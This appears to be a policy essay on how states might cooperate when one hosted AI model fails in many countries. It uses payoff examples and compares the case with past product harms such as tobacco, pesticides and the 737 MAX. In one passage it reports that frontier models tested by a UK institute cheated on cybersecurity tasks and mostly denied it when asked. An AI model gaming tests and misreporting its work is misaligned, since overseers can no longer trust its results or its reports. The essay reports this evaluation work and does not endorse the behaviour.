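Suppose it costs 20 to find a fault in a hosted model, and ten states would each gain 5 once the provider repairs it. A state that paid for the tests alone would lose 15, so none pays, although the ten together would gain 30. Mancur Olson gave the classic account of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a benefit reaches every member of a group, including those who don't pay, each member would rather leave the cost to the others. Tests that lead to repairs to a hosted model are a *public good* because the repairs reach every country.

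If all ten states share the cost, each pays 2 and gains 3, but a state that refuses to pay gains the full 5. A group of five might be more stable. Each member would pay 4 and gain 1. If one left, the other four would have to pay 5 each and would gain nothing, so they would probably give up the tests, and the state that left would lose the benefit too. Such a group might hold together without a binding promise, although every state would rather be one of the five that pay nothing.

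Olson also pointed out that a group is likely to get the benefit if one member gains more than the whole cost. A large state that would gain 25 from finding the fault pays the 20 itself, and the other nine benefit free. Britain already does something like this. Its AI Security Institute tested five of the most advanced models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Other governments can read these results without paying for the tests.

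However, a state that pays for its own tests will look for the faults that worry it most. The US government's voluntary testing framework covers models' ability to hack (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so it would probably miss bad advice about asthma. Suppose that tests in Kiswahili would cost 4 units of money, and that five East African states would each gain 2 units from them. The United States would gain nothing from these tests, so it wouldn't run them. None of the five states would pay for them alone, but if they shared the cost, they would have a combined net gain of 6 units.

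Testing institutes have tried to fill this gap together. Singapore's institute led an exercise in ten languages, for which participants translated more than 6,000 prompts (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. In several languages, including Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions. The exercise tested only two open-weight models, mostly in a single run per language, so the difference between English and other languages may be quite different in today's leading chatbots.

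The institutes did all this without a treaty, but a few of them did most of the technical work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the three joint exercises that the institutes' international network has published. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canada's institute running one either, so national income doesn't fully explain the division of work.

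In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to spot such errors had the least control over the scoring, though they do not claim that the division of work made the scoring less reliable. They found no joint exercise published after the July 2025 one, in which the United States did not take part.

Occasional tests need only volunteers and a common method. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports that the network has published a best-practice document. Testing every new model in Kiswahili, however, would need funding every year. A binding promise to pay could help with this, because each government would be tempted to cut its share once the others had committed theirs.

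Money alone would not be enough to test a hosted model before its release, because testers also need the provider's permission. Stan reported that Anthropic did not give Britain's institute its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026, while the White House was asking American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

### Warning other countries

Suppose a fault does 1 unit of harm per week in each of sixty countries. Kenya finds it after two weeks, and the others would take six weeks to find it themselves. If every government can act on a warning immediately, Kenya's warning would prevent 4 units of harm in each of the other 59 countries, or 236 in total, with almost no effort from Kenya. Next time Norway may be the first to notice, so every country has a reason to keep sharing warnings.

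Rivals can also gain from exchanging safety information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. It argues that some safety advances bring little competitive advantage and benefit everyone.

That is truer of some information than of other kinds. A warning that a chatbot underestimates asthma is safe to publish, but a warning about a way to get past a safeguard could help criminals, and a government might prefer to keep the method for its own spies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that rivals can work together more easily on safety protocols and verification methods than on shared evaluations or infrastructure. To share sensitive warnings,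 members would at least need to trust one another to keep them secret until the provider had fixed the fault.

Governments also need to hear about faults before they can warn others. President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If those reports go only to American officials, other governments will depend on what those officials choose to share.

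The least demanding useful agreement would be to exchange information in a common format, so that officials can tell whether two reports concern the same fault. This would help more with errors that look like isolated accidents in each country, such as a few patients waiting too long for treatment, than with a public scandal like Grok's. Governments would often still need the provider to repair the model.

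### Putting pressure on a provider together

In the two-state example, a state that blocked the chatbot lost 6 and, in the less useful case, prevented only 4 of harm, so neither state blocked it. A repair would be much better for both, because each would avoid the 4 of harm and keep the service.

Suppose the repair would cost the provider 20, and the provider earns 5 in each country. If one state threatens to block the chatbot unless the provider repairs it, the provider would rather lose 5 there than spend 20. It may also doubt the threat, since carrying it out would leave the state 2 worse off. If five states make the same threat together, the provider would lose 25 by refusing, so the repair is cheaper. Each of the five states then gains 4 without blocking the chatbot.

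The threat works only if the provider believes it. If the provider refuses, each of the five states would do better by backing out and keeping the chatbot, and the provider knows this. A binding agreement makes the threat more believable by making it harder to back out. This changes the earlier conclusion about treaties. An agreement to block the chatbot outright would leave each state worse off, but an agreement to block it unless the provider repairs it could benefit them all. The risk is that each state loses 2 if the provider still refuses.

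British ministers worry about regulating alone. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on the most advanced AI and said that no single country could pass one, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He feared that Britain would lose access to the best models. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to remove the risks. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

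Reynolds was describing a possible loss of access, and a minister who doesn't want to pass a law has a reason to stress the danger of passing it. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government had proposed broad powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The proposal was a clause in a cybersecurity bill, so ministers seem to object more to a separate AI law than to having power over foreign providers.

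It also matters who would cut off access. A group of user states can threaten a company's income, but that threat might not sway an American government that restricts a model for national security reasons, as it did with Fable 5.

Some governments are already making demands together. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. Providers can see from the call what these governments want, but it doesn't commit any of them to block a model whose provider refuses. The EU's member states have gone further by giving one regulator the power to act for all 27.

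### Fear of losing investment or trade

Suppose strict rules would prevent harm worth 3 in each of two countries, A and B. If only A adopts them, a company moves an investment worth 5 from A to B, so A loses 2 overall and B gains 5. If both adopt them, the company has no reason to move, and each country gains 3. But each country does better by keeping its rules loose, whatever the other does, so without an agreement neither adopts the strict ones. This is the same dilemma as that of the two countries with smoking factories, even though the harm here never crosses a border. A promise to keep the rules strict would therefore have to be binding.

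A treaty between A and B gives them less protection against retaliation by the provider's home state. If the United States imposes a tariff that costs each country with strict rules 5, then A and B each have a net loss of 2 when they adopt the rules together. They are better off only if the United States is less willing to punish several countries at once, or if it promises not to retaliate.

The American government has openly made such threats. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against all countries with digital taxes or regulations, Tom's Hardware reported. In July 2026, he vowed new tariffs on the EU over a $1 billion fine for Google, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026). The United States has also barred five Europeans from entry for allegedly pressing technology companies to censor American views,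 according to Nolan's *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* (2026).

Britain has had a lot at stake in its technology partnership with the United States. When the two countries agreed on it, American companies announced £31 billion of investment, mostly in AI infrastructure (Kirkwood, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, 2026). The United States later suspended the deal in protest at British digital rules (Asia Business Daily, *US Warns of Retaliation Against EU Over Big Tech Regulations*). Talks restarted in 2026 but remained stuck on Britain's digital tax and online safety rules (Kirkwood, 2026). Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure American officials that he wouldn't target their technology companies (PoliticsHome, *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy*, 2026).

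It is harder to establish whether such pressure changes laws. In *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, Giardini (2025) compared digital policy around the world in the eight months before and after an American memorandum criticising foreign digital rules. New restrictions on moving data across borders fell by about a quarter, and developments in direct taxes on digital business fell by more than half. But his total count of policy developments fell by only about 4 percent, from 2,428 to 2,328, so governments did not stop regulating.

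Giardini does not claim that the pressure caused these changes. The cause is clearer in some individual cases, such as Canada's decision to drop its digital services tax so that trade talks could continue. Few of these cases concern AI safety. The closest example is Britain, which reportedly delayed its AI law to align with the United States.

The United States has also written limits on regulation into trade agreements. *The New Containment Doctrine*, from the American think tank CSIS, lists six countries that have signed binding clauses against measures that discriminate against American digital services: Argentina, El Salvador, Guatemala, Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia. None of the agreements had taken effect when CSIS wrote, and only Malaysia's includes a right to regulate in the public interest. A strict rule on chatbots could lead to a dispute under these clauses if it mostly affected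 American companies, as almost any such rule would.

Larger economies have resisted more. Brazil kept its bill on digital markets despite an American trade investigation, and the EU has refused to negotiate over its main platform laws. The United States threatened South Korea with 25 percent tariffs, mainly to make it carry out an existing trade deal, but frustration over Korean digital rules made the dispute worse, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Trade Spat With South Korea Driven by Tech Laws, Gridlock* (2026). Some of the threats may also be bluffs. Digital Watch's *Digital rules dispute deepens as US administration avoids trade retaliation* reports that American officials called a pause in trade talks with Britain, the EU and South Korea a negotiating tactic.

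The Grok episode suggests that trade pressure does not stop governments from acting on an obvious harm. Indonesia and Malaysia had made digital trade commitments to the United States by December 2025, and a month later they became the first countries to block Grok. Britain opened its investigation into X while the technology deal was in dispute. According to the British minister David Lammy, Vice President JD Vance agreed that the images were unacceptable, so the United States had less reason to retaliate. Governments may be more cautious about a rule that requires tests for errors nobody has yet noticed.

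Britain's current plan depends on other countries acting with it. Burnham wants G20 members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, and he told Parliament that common principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A government might take this approach because it wanted strict rules but feared adopting them alone, or because it wanted to put off a difficult law.

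### The cost of different national rules

Suppose sixty countries each require their own safety report on a model, and each report costs the provider 1 unit. If they all accepted a single report that cost 6 units, the provider would save 54 units without making the model any less safe. Such a standard needs little enforcement, because a country would have little to gain by going back to its own format. Doing so would make the provider's work harder and might delay the country's access to new models.

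Oweke contrasts Singapore's voluntary frameworks and India's non-binding guidelines with Brazil's draft law, which sets rules according to risk. He argues that such differences make it hard for companies to comply across borders and weaken shared rules on who is responsible when something goes wrong. Providers might therefore support a government that wanted a common standard.

Providers' support would have limits, though. Even a weak common rule would save them money, and a provider that now spends 60 on separate reports would oppose a common rule that cost it 100. Governments may also disagree about how strict the rule should be, even if they would all follow it once it was set.

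Countries can agree more easily on how to test a model than on how safe it must be. In the ten-language exercise, the institutes used the same annotation guide and measures, so they could compare results for Kiswahili and French. On this basis, regulators could accept one another's tests and still decide for themselves which models to allow. They would need a common standard and some trust in foreign testers, but not a treaty.

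### When no country has help to spare

Countries often help one another in emergencies because disasters rarely strike everywhere at once. Suppose each of fifty countries has 10 specialists who can get hospitals working again after a model fails, and a country where this happens needs 30. If the model fails in only one country, that country can easily borrow 20 specialists from the other 49. If it fails in all fifty, they need 1,500 specialists but have only 500, so no country has any to lend.

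One country's choice of model affects the others. If Norway's hospitals use a different model from Kenya's, Norway may be able to help when Kenya's fails. Norway is unlikely to count this benefit when it chooses a model, so countries may rely on the same model more than is good for them as a group. However, a rule requiring variety would be a crude remedy because models from different providers share many weaknesses.

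No AI failure in 2025 or 2026 has clearly tested this idea. The outages of 3 September lasted only hours, and Anthropic's other models kept working when it switched off Fable 5. Business Quarter reports that Britain has offered to share its AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries, which could help one of them after a failure there. If the same fault also hit British hospitals, the institute would presumably help those hospitals first.

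At a minimum, governments could usefully agree in advance on whom each should call and which services a provider should restore first. A country can keep its own backup without a treaty. A promise to lend specialists when a failure affects many countries at once would have to be binding, because every government would want to keep its specialists at home. For the same reason, governments would be more likely to break this promise than any other.

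### Can one large market set the rule for everyone?

Joint rules might be unnecessary if a market as large as the EU could regulate for the whole world, an influence known as the *Brussels Effect*. CSIS explains that companies comply with EU rules because the market is too large to ignore, then apply the same rules elsewhere because following different ones is expensive.

A provider will make a repair ordered by the EU in every country only if that costs less than making a separate European version. Suppose a separate version would cost the provider 10, and repairing the model everywhere would cost it 4 in lost business outside Europe. The provider would then repair the model for everyone. If users elsewhere liked the faulty feature so much that removing it would cost 30, the provider would make two versions.

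Other governments may also copy a European law. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can use their power, has inspired a bill in Brazil, and India, Japan and Britain have considered similar rules. This is good evidence that European laws spread, but weaker evidence that companies change their products worldwide, since each of these governments has had to consider its own law. The United States is trying to discourage such copying. According to Asia Business Daily, its trade office warned that it would take a similar approach to countries that follow the EU's strategy.

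In response to the Grok scandal, X restricted photo editing worldwide, though nobody has shown that the EU in particular caused this. But X used a geoblock for image generation, which shows how easily the provider of a hosted model can follow one country's law without changing the service elsewhere.

A large market's influence therefore probably depends on where the fault is. Training and testing a second set of weights is expensive, so a provider that has to retrain a model for Europe has good reason to offer the result everywhere. A filter on the provider's servers is much easier to switch on for one region. If a European order led OpenAI to correct the asthma advice by retraining, patients in Lagos would probably benefit too, but they might not if OpenAI instead added a filter for European users.

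Like a home state, a country with a large market has little reason to look for faults that hurt only people elsewhere. Somebody in East Africa would have to find an error that appears only in Kiswahili, and would then need either help from a country with a larger market or enough allies to make the provider respond.

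## Have earlier product harms in many countries led to treaties?

Cigarettes, pesticides, leaded petrol, a Boeing airliner and a French brand of breast implant have each hurt people in many countries, mostly through use in the victims' own countries. Governments wrote new global treaties on tobacco and on hazardous chemicals, including pesticides. They dealt with the other three through national bans, technical help or existing binding rules. All five caused parallel harm, so that alone can't explain why only two led to new global treaties.

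### Leaded petrol

Fuel companies began adding lead to petrol in 1922 to make engines run better, and by the 1970s almost all petrol contained it, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021). Lead from exhaust causes heart disease and strokes and damages children's brains. UNEP's *Final review of scientific information on lead* (2010) found that lead stays in the air for only days or weeks and mainly travels local, national or regional distances. Sources outside Europe contributed no more than 5 percent of the lead that settled in Europe each year, although this estimate relied mostly on emissions data from 1990.

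The harm from leaded petrol is close to purely parallel, and a government could end most of it by banning the fuel at home. Japan was the first country to ban it completely, in 1986, according to Our World in Data. The American ban for road vehicles took full effect only in 1996 and the EU's in 2000, so the 1980s seem too early a date for UNEP's statement that most rich countries had prohibited it. Rich countries had another reason to act, because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. India phased out leaded petrol between 1994 and 2000, partly because its Supreme Court wanted cars to have these converters, according to Down To Earth (2021).

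In 2002, 117 countries, nearly all of them low- or middle-income, still used leaded petrol. In the two-state example, a government that has never heard of a fault counts the benefit of a ban as zero, and something similar seems to have happened with leaded petrol. Benin's environment minister, Luc Gnacadja, banned it soon after a single briefing on lead's health effects. He told National Geographic that it helped to know the fuel was costing his country 1.2 percent of its GDP in lost earnings.

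UNEP led a partnership of governments, companies and campaign groups that supplied this kind of information. It also paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya, and published a study to disprove the belief that unleaded petrol damages engines. UNEP staff urged governments to import unleaded petrol if local producers refused to make it, and oil engineers helped African refineries to switch. All this made a ban seem more worthwhile and cost less, without any government having to make a binding promise to another. Twenty-five sub-Saharan countries agreed to phase out leaded petrol in the Dakar Declaration, but this was a political commitment. The head of the campaign credited its success partly to a "voluntary approach".

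By June 2006, the number of countries using leaded petrol had fallen from 117 to 28. The remaining countries took much longer, and Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. UNEP estimates that the phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths each year, but this figure is rough because it is extrapolated from American data to the whole world. A treaty might have led the last few countries to stop sooner, but it could hardly have worked much faster for the first 89.

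However, Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Long-range transboundary air pollution* (2022) describes a regional treaty, a 1998 protocol on heavy metals in force since 29 December 2003, that requires its members to phase out leaded petrol. Its members are mainly in Europe and North America. The preamble, which InforMEA reproduces, gives as a reason that these emissions are "transported across national boundaries". Distances within Europe are short, so lead that travels only regionally can still land in another country. Governments therefore made a binding rule where the fumes crossed borders, but relied on a voluntary campaign where they mostly did not. Many of the countries that accepted the rule were already giving up leaded petrol and had little to lose by promising to do so, which weakens this comparison.

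Distance also mattered to UNEP's member governments when they considered global action on lead. They wanted the scientific review they had requested to inform that decision to focus on how far lead travels through the environment. No global lead treaty followed. In 2013, governments adopted the Minamata Convention on mercury, which can stay in the air for months and travel around the world.

### Tobacco

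Smoking harms smokers and the people around them, wherever the cigarettes come from. A government can do a lot to reduce this harm without other countries' help. Burci (2020), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, reports that from the 1960s a number of countries, most of them rich, introduced controls that gradually reduced smoking. Countries still made a treaty on tobacco, which had 181 parties by January 2020.

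Countries in the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in 1996 to work towards a convention on tobacco control. They negotiated from October 2000 to February 2003 and adopted the text on 21 May 2003, and it took effect on 27 February 2005. The talks nearly failed. After four of the six sessions, the delegates had agreed on almost nothing, partly because health officials with no treaty experience refused to compromise. They later had to give up an unconditional ban on tobacco advertising. The final text (WHO, 2003) requires each country to ban all tobacco advertising only as far as its constitution allows.

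The convention also requires health warnings on packets, forbids misleading words such as "light", and requires governments to protect people from smoke in workplaces and on public transport. Burci finds it striking that most of these measures are "essentially domestic and ostensibly not justifying an international treaty." He gives two main reasons why governments still wanted them in a treaty. An agreed international standard would help a government resist pressure from the industry, and a health ministry could cite its country's obligations when asking for money or political support.

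Both reasons resemble Moravcsik's explanation of the European human rights convention, which is that governments use an outside commitment to lock in a policy. But the tobacco convention has much weaker enforcement. Countries may accept compulsory arbitration when they join, though none had by 2020. The United States, home of Philip Morris, signed the convention in 2004 but has never ratified it.

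Governments also wanted a tobacco treaty because they feared that trade and investment agreements would stop them from regulating tobacco. In the 1990s, it had become easier for tobacco companies to sell and invest abroad. Philip Morris later brought a claim against Uruguay over its rules on cigarette packets. Arbitrators rejected the claim in 2016, relying partly on the tobacco convention, so the treaty gave a small country some protection against a much richer company.

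### Hazardous chemicals

By the 1980s, rich countries had banned or restricted many pesticides at home while their companies kept selling them abroad. Farm workers in the importing countries could fall ill from chemicals that the exporting country considered too dangerous for its own farms. The exporting country had little reason to act because it had already protected its own people. An importing country could refuse a chemical, but only if it knew about the danger and had enough inspectors to keep the chemical out.

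The Rotterdam Convention deals with both problems through *prior informed consent*, meaning that a country learns about a dangerous chemical and decides whether to accept it before any arrives. The treaty text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (2004), sets out these steps:

1. A country that bans or severely restricts a chemical notifies the convention's secretariat within 90 days, and the secretariat sends a summary to every member.
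2. Once countries from two regions of the world have sent valid notices about the same chemical, an expert committee reviews it. The members then decide together whether to list it.
3. Each member has nine months to say whether it will accept imports of a listed chemical, refuse them or set conditions.
4. Exporting countries must make their companies obey that decision within six months of hearing about it.

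Listing a chemical does not ban it, and countries can still make different choices. But a country that refuses imports must also stop making the chemical for its own use, so it can't use a health rule to protect a local manufacturer. A developing country can also start the listing process alone if a very hazardous pesticide is causing problems under local conditions. This is useful when a product is reasonably safe for farmers with protective clothing but dangerous without it.

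The Rotterdam Convention followed years of voluntary codes. According to the convention's own history, two UN agencies introduced a code on pesticides in 1985 and one on chemicals in 1987, then added prior informed consent to both in 1989. Hough dates the first code to 1986 and links it to the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments called for a binding agreement by 2000. They concluded talks in March 1998 and adopted the convention on 10 September that year, but it took effect only on 24 February 2004.

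The binding part mainly concerns exporting countries, because an exporter loses sales by enforcing another country's refusal and so has a reason to ignore it. It is less clear how much the legal duty added in practice, because over 170 countries had already named officials to run the procedure while it was voluntary. The convention also has a weakness: members can list a chemical only by consensus, and a few countries have repeatedly used this rule to block the listing of chrysotile asbestos since 2006.

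### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could repeatedly push the plane's nose down when a sensor gave a false reading. Airlines around the world flew planes with the same software, so this was a common-mode failure. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

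China acted first after the second crash. Its aviation regulator told Chinese airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX 8 by 6 p.m. on 11 March, and Ethiopia and Indonesia also grounded it (Sito and Lee, *Aviation regulators of China, elsewhere ordered Boeing’s 737 MAX 8 to stop*). Singapore and the EU followed on 12 March, but the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), continued to support the plane. On the morning of 13 March, Fortune (2019) was still describing a "global standoff" as Hong Kong, Lebanon and Thailand added their own bans.

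The FAA reversed its position later that day. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, had said a day earlier that there was no basis for grounding the plane. He now said new evidence from the wreckage showed similarities between the two crashes, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Pressure from abroad may have mattered too. South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* observed that the other groundings forced American officials to explain themselves. But the wreckage evidence arrived at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

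The FAA's 2019 grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes*, covered American airlines and flights in American airspace. It did not stop foreign airlines from flying the plane elsewhere. Boeing also could not switch off planes it had sold. In that respect, the planes were more like copies of an open-weight model than like Fable 5.

Each country could protect people in its own airspace, but not its citizens flying elsewhere. Eighteen Canadians died on the Ethiopian flight, and Canada could not have saved them by grounding Canadian planes. Their deaths were spillover from Canada's point of view, because they would have happened even if no Canadian airline had used the MAX. Mostly, though, countries depended on one another for testing. The Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty since 1944, requires countries to recognise one another's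 safety certificates for aircraft if these meet common minimum standards. Regulators abroad had therefore relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the MAX.

That approval was badly flawed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". After the first crash, the FAA had estimated internally that the fault, if left unfixed, could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within three days of the second crash, but more than four months after the first. Earlier access to the FAA's analysis might have helped other regulators more than any new power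 to ground planes.

No new treaty followed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The existing aviation treaty already set out how countries should investigate a crash together, and left each country in control of its own airspace. The United States tightened its certification law in December 2020. Regulators abroad also became less willing to rely on the FAA. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, but the EU waited until January 2021, and passenger flights in China resumed only in January 2023.

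### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Around 300,000 women in 65 countries had its implants, which ruptured more often than other brands. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and France suspended sales at the end of that month. Within days, Britain's regulator told surgeons to stop using the implants.

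Any country could stop further sales on its own, but this didn't help women who already had the implants, and governments gave them different advice. In December 2011, France recommended that women have them removed even without signs of a rupture. Britain decided in January 2012 that the evidence did not justify removal for everyone. An EU scientific committee later found no reliable evidence that a ruptured PIP implant was more dangerous than a ruptured implant of another brand. One country's choice did not endanger another's patients, so governments had little to negotiate about.

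As with the MAX, the countries depended on one another's safety checks. EU rules allowed an approved private body in one member state to certify a manufacturer for the whole European market. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified PIP, and patients in every other member state relied on that certificate. In 2000, American inspectors checking PIP's saline implants found serious faults at its factory. Their warning letter was public, but countries missed it, and European sales of the company's silicone implants continued for another ten years.

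The EU tightened its supervision of certifying bodies in 2013. A new regulation on medical devices followed on 5 April 2017 and began to apply on 26 May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. It requires certifying bodies to inspect each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years. The EU had started reviewing the old rules in 2008, before the scandal, so PIP probably made the reform stricter but did not start it.

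### The five cases compared

| Product | Harm | Could a country stop it alone? | How countries depended on one another | What followed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Brain damage, heart disease and strokes | Mostly, if it knew the danger and could get other fuel | Information and technical help; some lead crossed borders | National bans, a UN campaign and a regional treaty | 35 years from the first full ban to the last |
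| Tobacco | Disease in smokers and people near them | Partly, but smuggling and foreign advertising weakened its rules | Smuggling, advertising and trade law | WHO convention | Almost 9 years from the decision to pursue a treaty until it took effect |
| Hazardous chemicals | Poisoning and pollution | Only if it knew the danger and could police imports | Warnings and exporters' cooperation | Rotterdam Convention | 13 years from the first voluntary code to the treaty, then over 5 until it took effect |
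| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Mostly, within its own airspace | Reliance on American certification | Groundings under an existing treaty | 3 days after the second crash |
| PIP implants | Frequent ruptures | It could stop sales but not undo past operations | Reliance on a certificate from another country | National withdrawals and new EU law | Days to stop sales in France and Britain, 11 years until the new regulation applied |

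The MAX, implant and leaded petrol cases led to no new treaty, but in the first two, countries already had common rules. Regulators could act quickly on the MAX partly because an aviation treaty already existed. EU members were already bound by common rules on implants and could change them without negotiating a new treaty. Leaded petrol is the only case in which countries removed a dangerous product almost everywhere with no global treaty about it, and even then they needed years of help from a UN agency.

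Treaties were also much too slow for an emergency. Even if governments had started work on a treaty on the 737 MAX the day after the first crash and moved as fast as they did on tobacco, it would have taken effect in 2027. The treaties that helped in an emergency had been written long before it.

### Do smuggling and advertising explain the tobacco treaty?

The timing suggests that parallel harm was not the main cause of the tobacco treaty. Evidence that smoking kills had been building since the 1950s, and WHO had worked on tobacco since 1970, but the idea of a treaty gained support only in the 1990s. Smoking had harmed people in many countries throughout that time, but by the 1990s a few huge companies dominated the industry, and freer trade and investment had helped them expand in poorer countries. WHO presents the convention as a response to factors with cross-border effects, including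 trade, foreign investment, international advertising and smuggling. WHO would naturally stress these factors when defending its own treaty, but the dates support its account.

Smuggling from one country can weaken another's rules. If smokers in country A can buy cheap cigarettes smuggled from B, a tobacco tax in A prevents less harm, just as blocking a chatbot prevents less harm when users can get around the block. Tobacco taxes also bring in money, so a country often has good reason to raise them despite some smuggling. But A would still gain if B stopped the smugglers, which B may have little reason to do without an agreement.

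The convention's later history supports this, at least for smuggling. Its members have added only one protocol, on illicit trade, which they adopted in 2012 and which took effect on 25 September 2018. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) lists no other. The protocol requires an international system for tracking tobacco products and sets out how countries should help one another with investigations and extradition. The eight sets of guidelines on the convention's other rules, most of which concern what governments do at home, are not binding.

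Advertising is weaker evidence. The convention required members to consider a second protocol, on cross-border advertising, but they have not adopted one. A country can already ban advertisements from abroad, though the ban is hard to enforce against foreign broadcasts. The convention therefore also calls for each member to stop advertisements that originate in its territory, again as far as its constitution allows.

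These cross-border links don't explain everything in the convention. Governments concerned only with smuggling and advertising could have written a short treaty on those two problems and left health warnings and smoke-free workplaces to national law. The desire to lock in domestic rules better explains why the convention covers warnings and workplaces. Burci also gives much of the credit for the convention to Gro Harlem Brundtland, who led WHO at the time and made tobacco one of her main causes.

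Alcohol kills people in most countries, large companies advertise it internationally, and smugglers trade in it, but it has no treaty like the tobacco convention. Burci describes that convention as the only one that regulates a legal but inherently unhealthy consumer product in order to reduce its effects on health. Similar harm in many countries therefore does not reliably lead to a treaty, even when combined with smuggling and foreign advertising. Governments were also unusually willing to treat the tobacco industry as an opponent, as few would treat brewers, and the convention requires them to protect their health policies from the industry's influence.

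The role of trade is clearer in the Rotterdam Convention. It sets detailed duties for international trade in a pesticide but does not require a country to stop making and spraying the same pesticide at home. A treaty aimed at parallel harm itself would have covered domestic production and use as well as trade.

However, smuggled cigarettes and imported pesticides usually cause parallel harm, not spillover. Smuggled cigarettes would do no harm in a country where nobody smoked, and an imported pesticide mostly harms people because someone in their own country sprays it. But the products themselves cross the border, and the importing country finds them hard to control without the exporting country's help. This interdependence explains the two treaties better than either parallel harm or spillover does.

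### Warning shots

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to cooperate only after a "warning shot", an event that makes a future danger feel real without being a global catastrophe. A recent comparison of such events looked at nuclear accidents, damage to the ozone layer and several epidemics. It concluded that international agreements are more likely under five conditions:

- a capable international body already exists
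- the cause is clear
- the harm is transnational
- governments' political interests are aligned
- a workable solution is available

The contrast between two nuclear accidents seems to support the condition about transnational harm. The 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe and led to two binding conventions within five months, while the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did almost no damage outside the plant and led mainly to changes in American rules. But Chernobyl was also far more destructive, and the Soviet government tried to hide it, so the contrast alone can't show which of these differences mattered most.

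Another problem is that the definition of transnational harm covers both damage that crosses borders, such as fallout from Chernobyl, and damage that affects many countries directly, such as bad advice from a faulty chatbot in sixty countries. Someone could therefore count the chatbot's advice as transnational harm and expect an agreement, even though the evidence from Chernobyl is about damage that crosses borders. All five products in the table also hurt people in many countries directly. If direct harm in many countries is enough to meet the condition, all five products met it, so it can't explain why only tobacco and chemicals led to new global treaties.

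The comparison would be more useful if it separated the two kinds of harm, though harm that crosses borders doesn't guarantee a strong agreement either. Covid-19 spread from country to country, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

The other conditions fit the product cases better. WHO already existed when governments decided to regulate tobacco together, although it had never used its power to make treaties. Two UN agencies had tested prior informed consent for years before it became binding. With leaded petrol, the cause of the harm was clear, a substitute was available and a UN body could lead the work, but these conditions helped to produce a voluntary campaign rather than a global treaty. The conditions may make any kind of cooperation easier without determining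 whether it has to be binding.

Five products are too few to settle the matter. They differ in how deadly they were, how quickly they did harm and how rich their makers were, and any of these differences could have affected whether a treaty followed. Both new global treaties were made between 1998 and 2003, when governments may have been more willing to sign treaties than they are now. The count also depends on which products are included. Adding thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in many countries around 1960, and the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers worldwide in July 2024 would make it two new treaties out of seven. A fairer test would begin with a full list of products that hurt people in many countries, including the many whose recalls hardly anyone remembers because each country handled them at home.

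## What international rules would fit a shared model failure?

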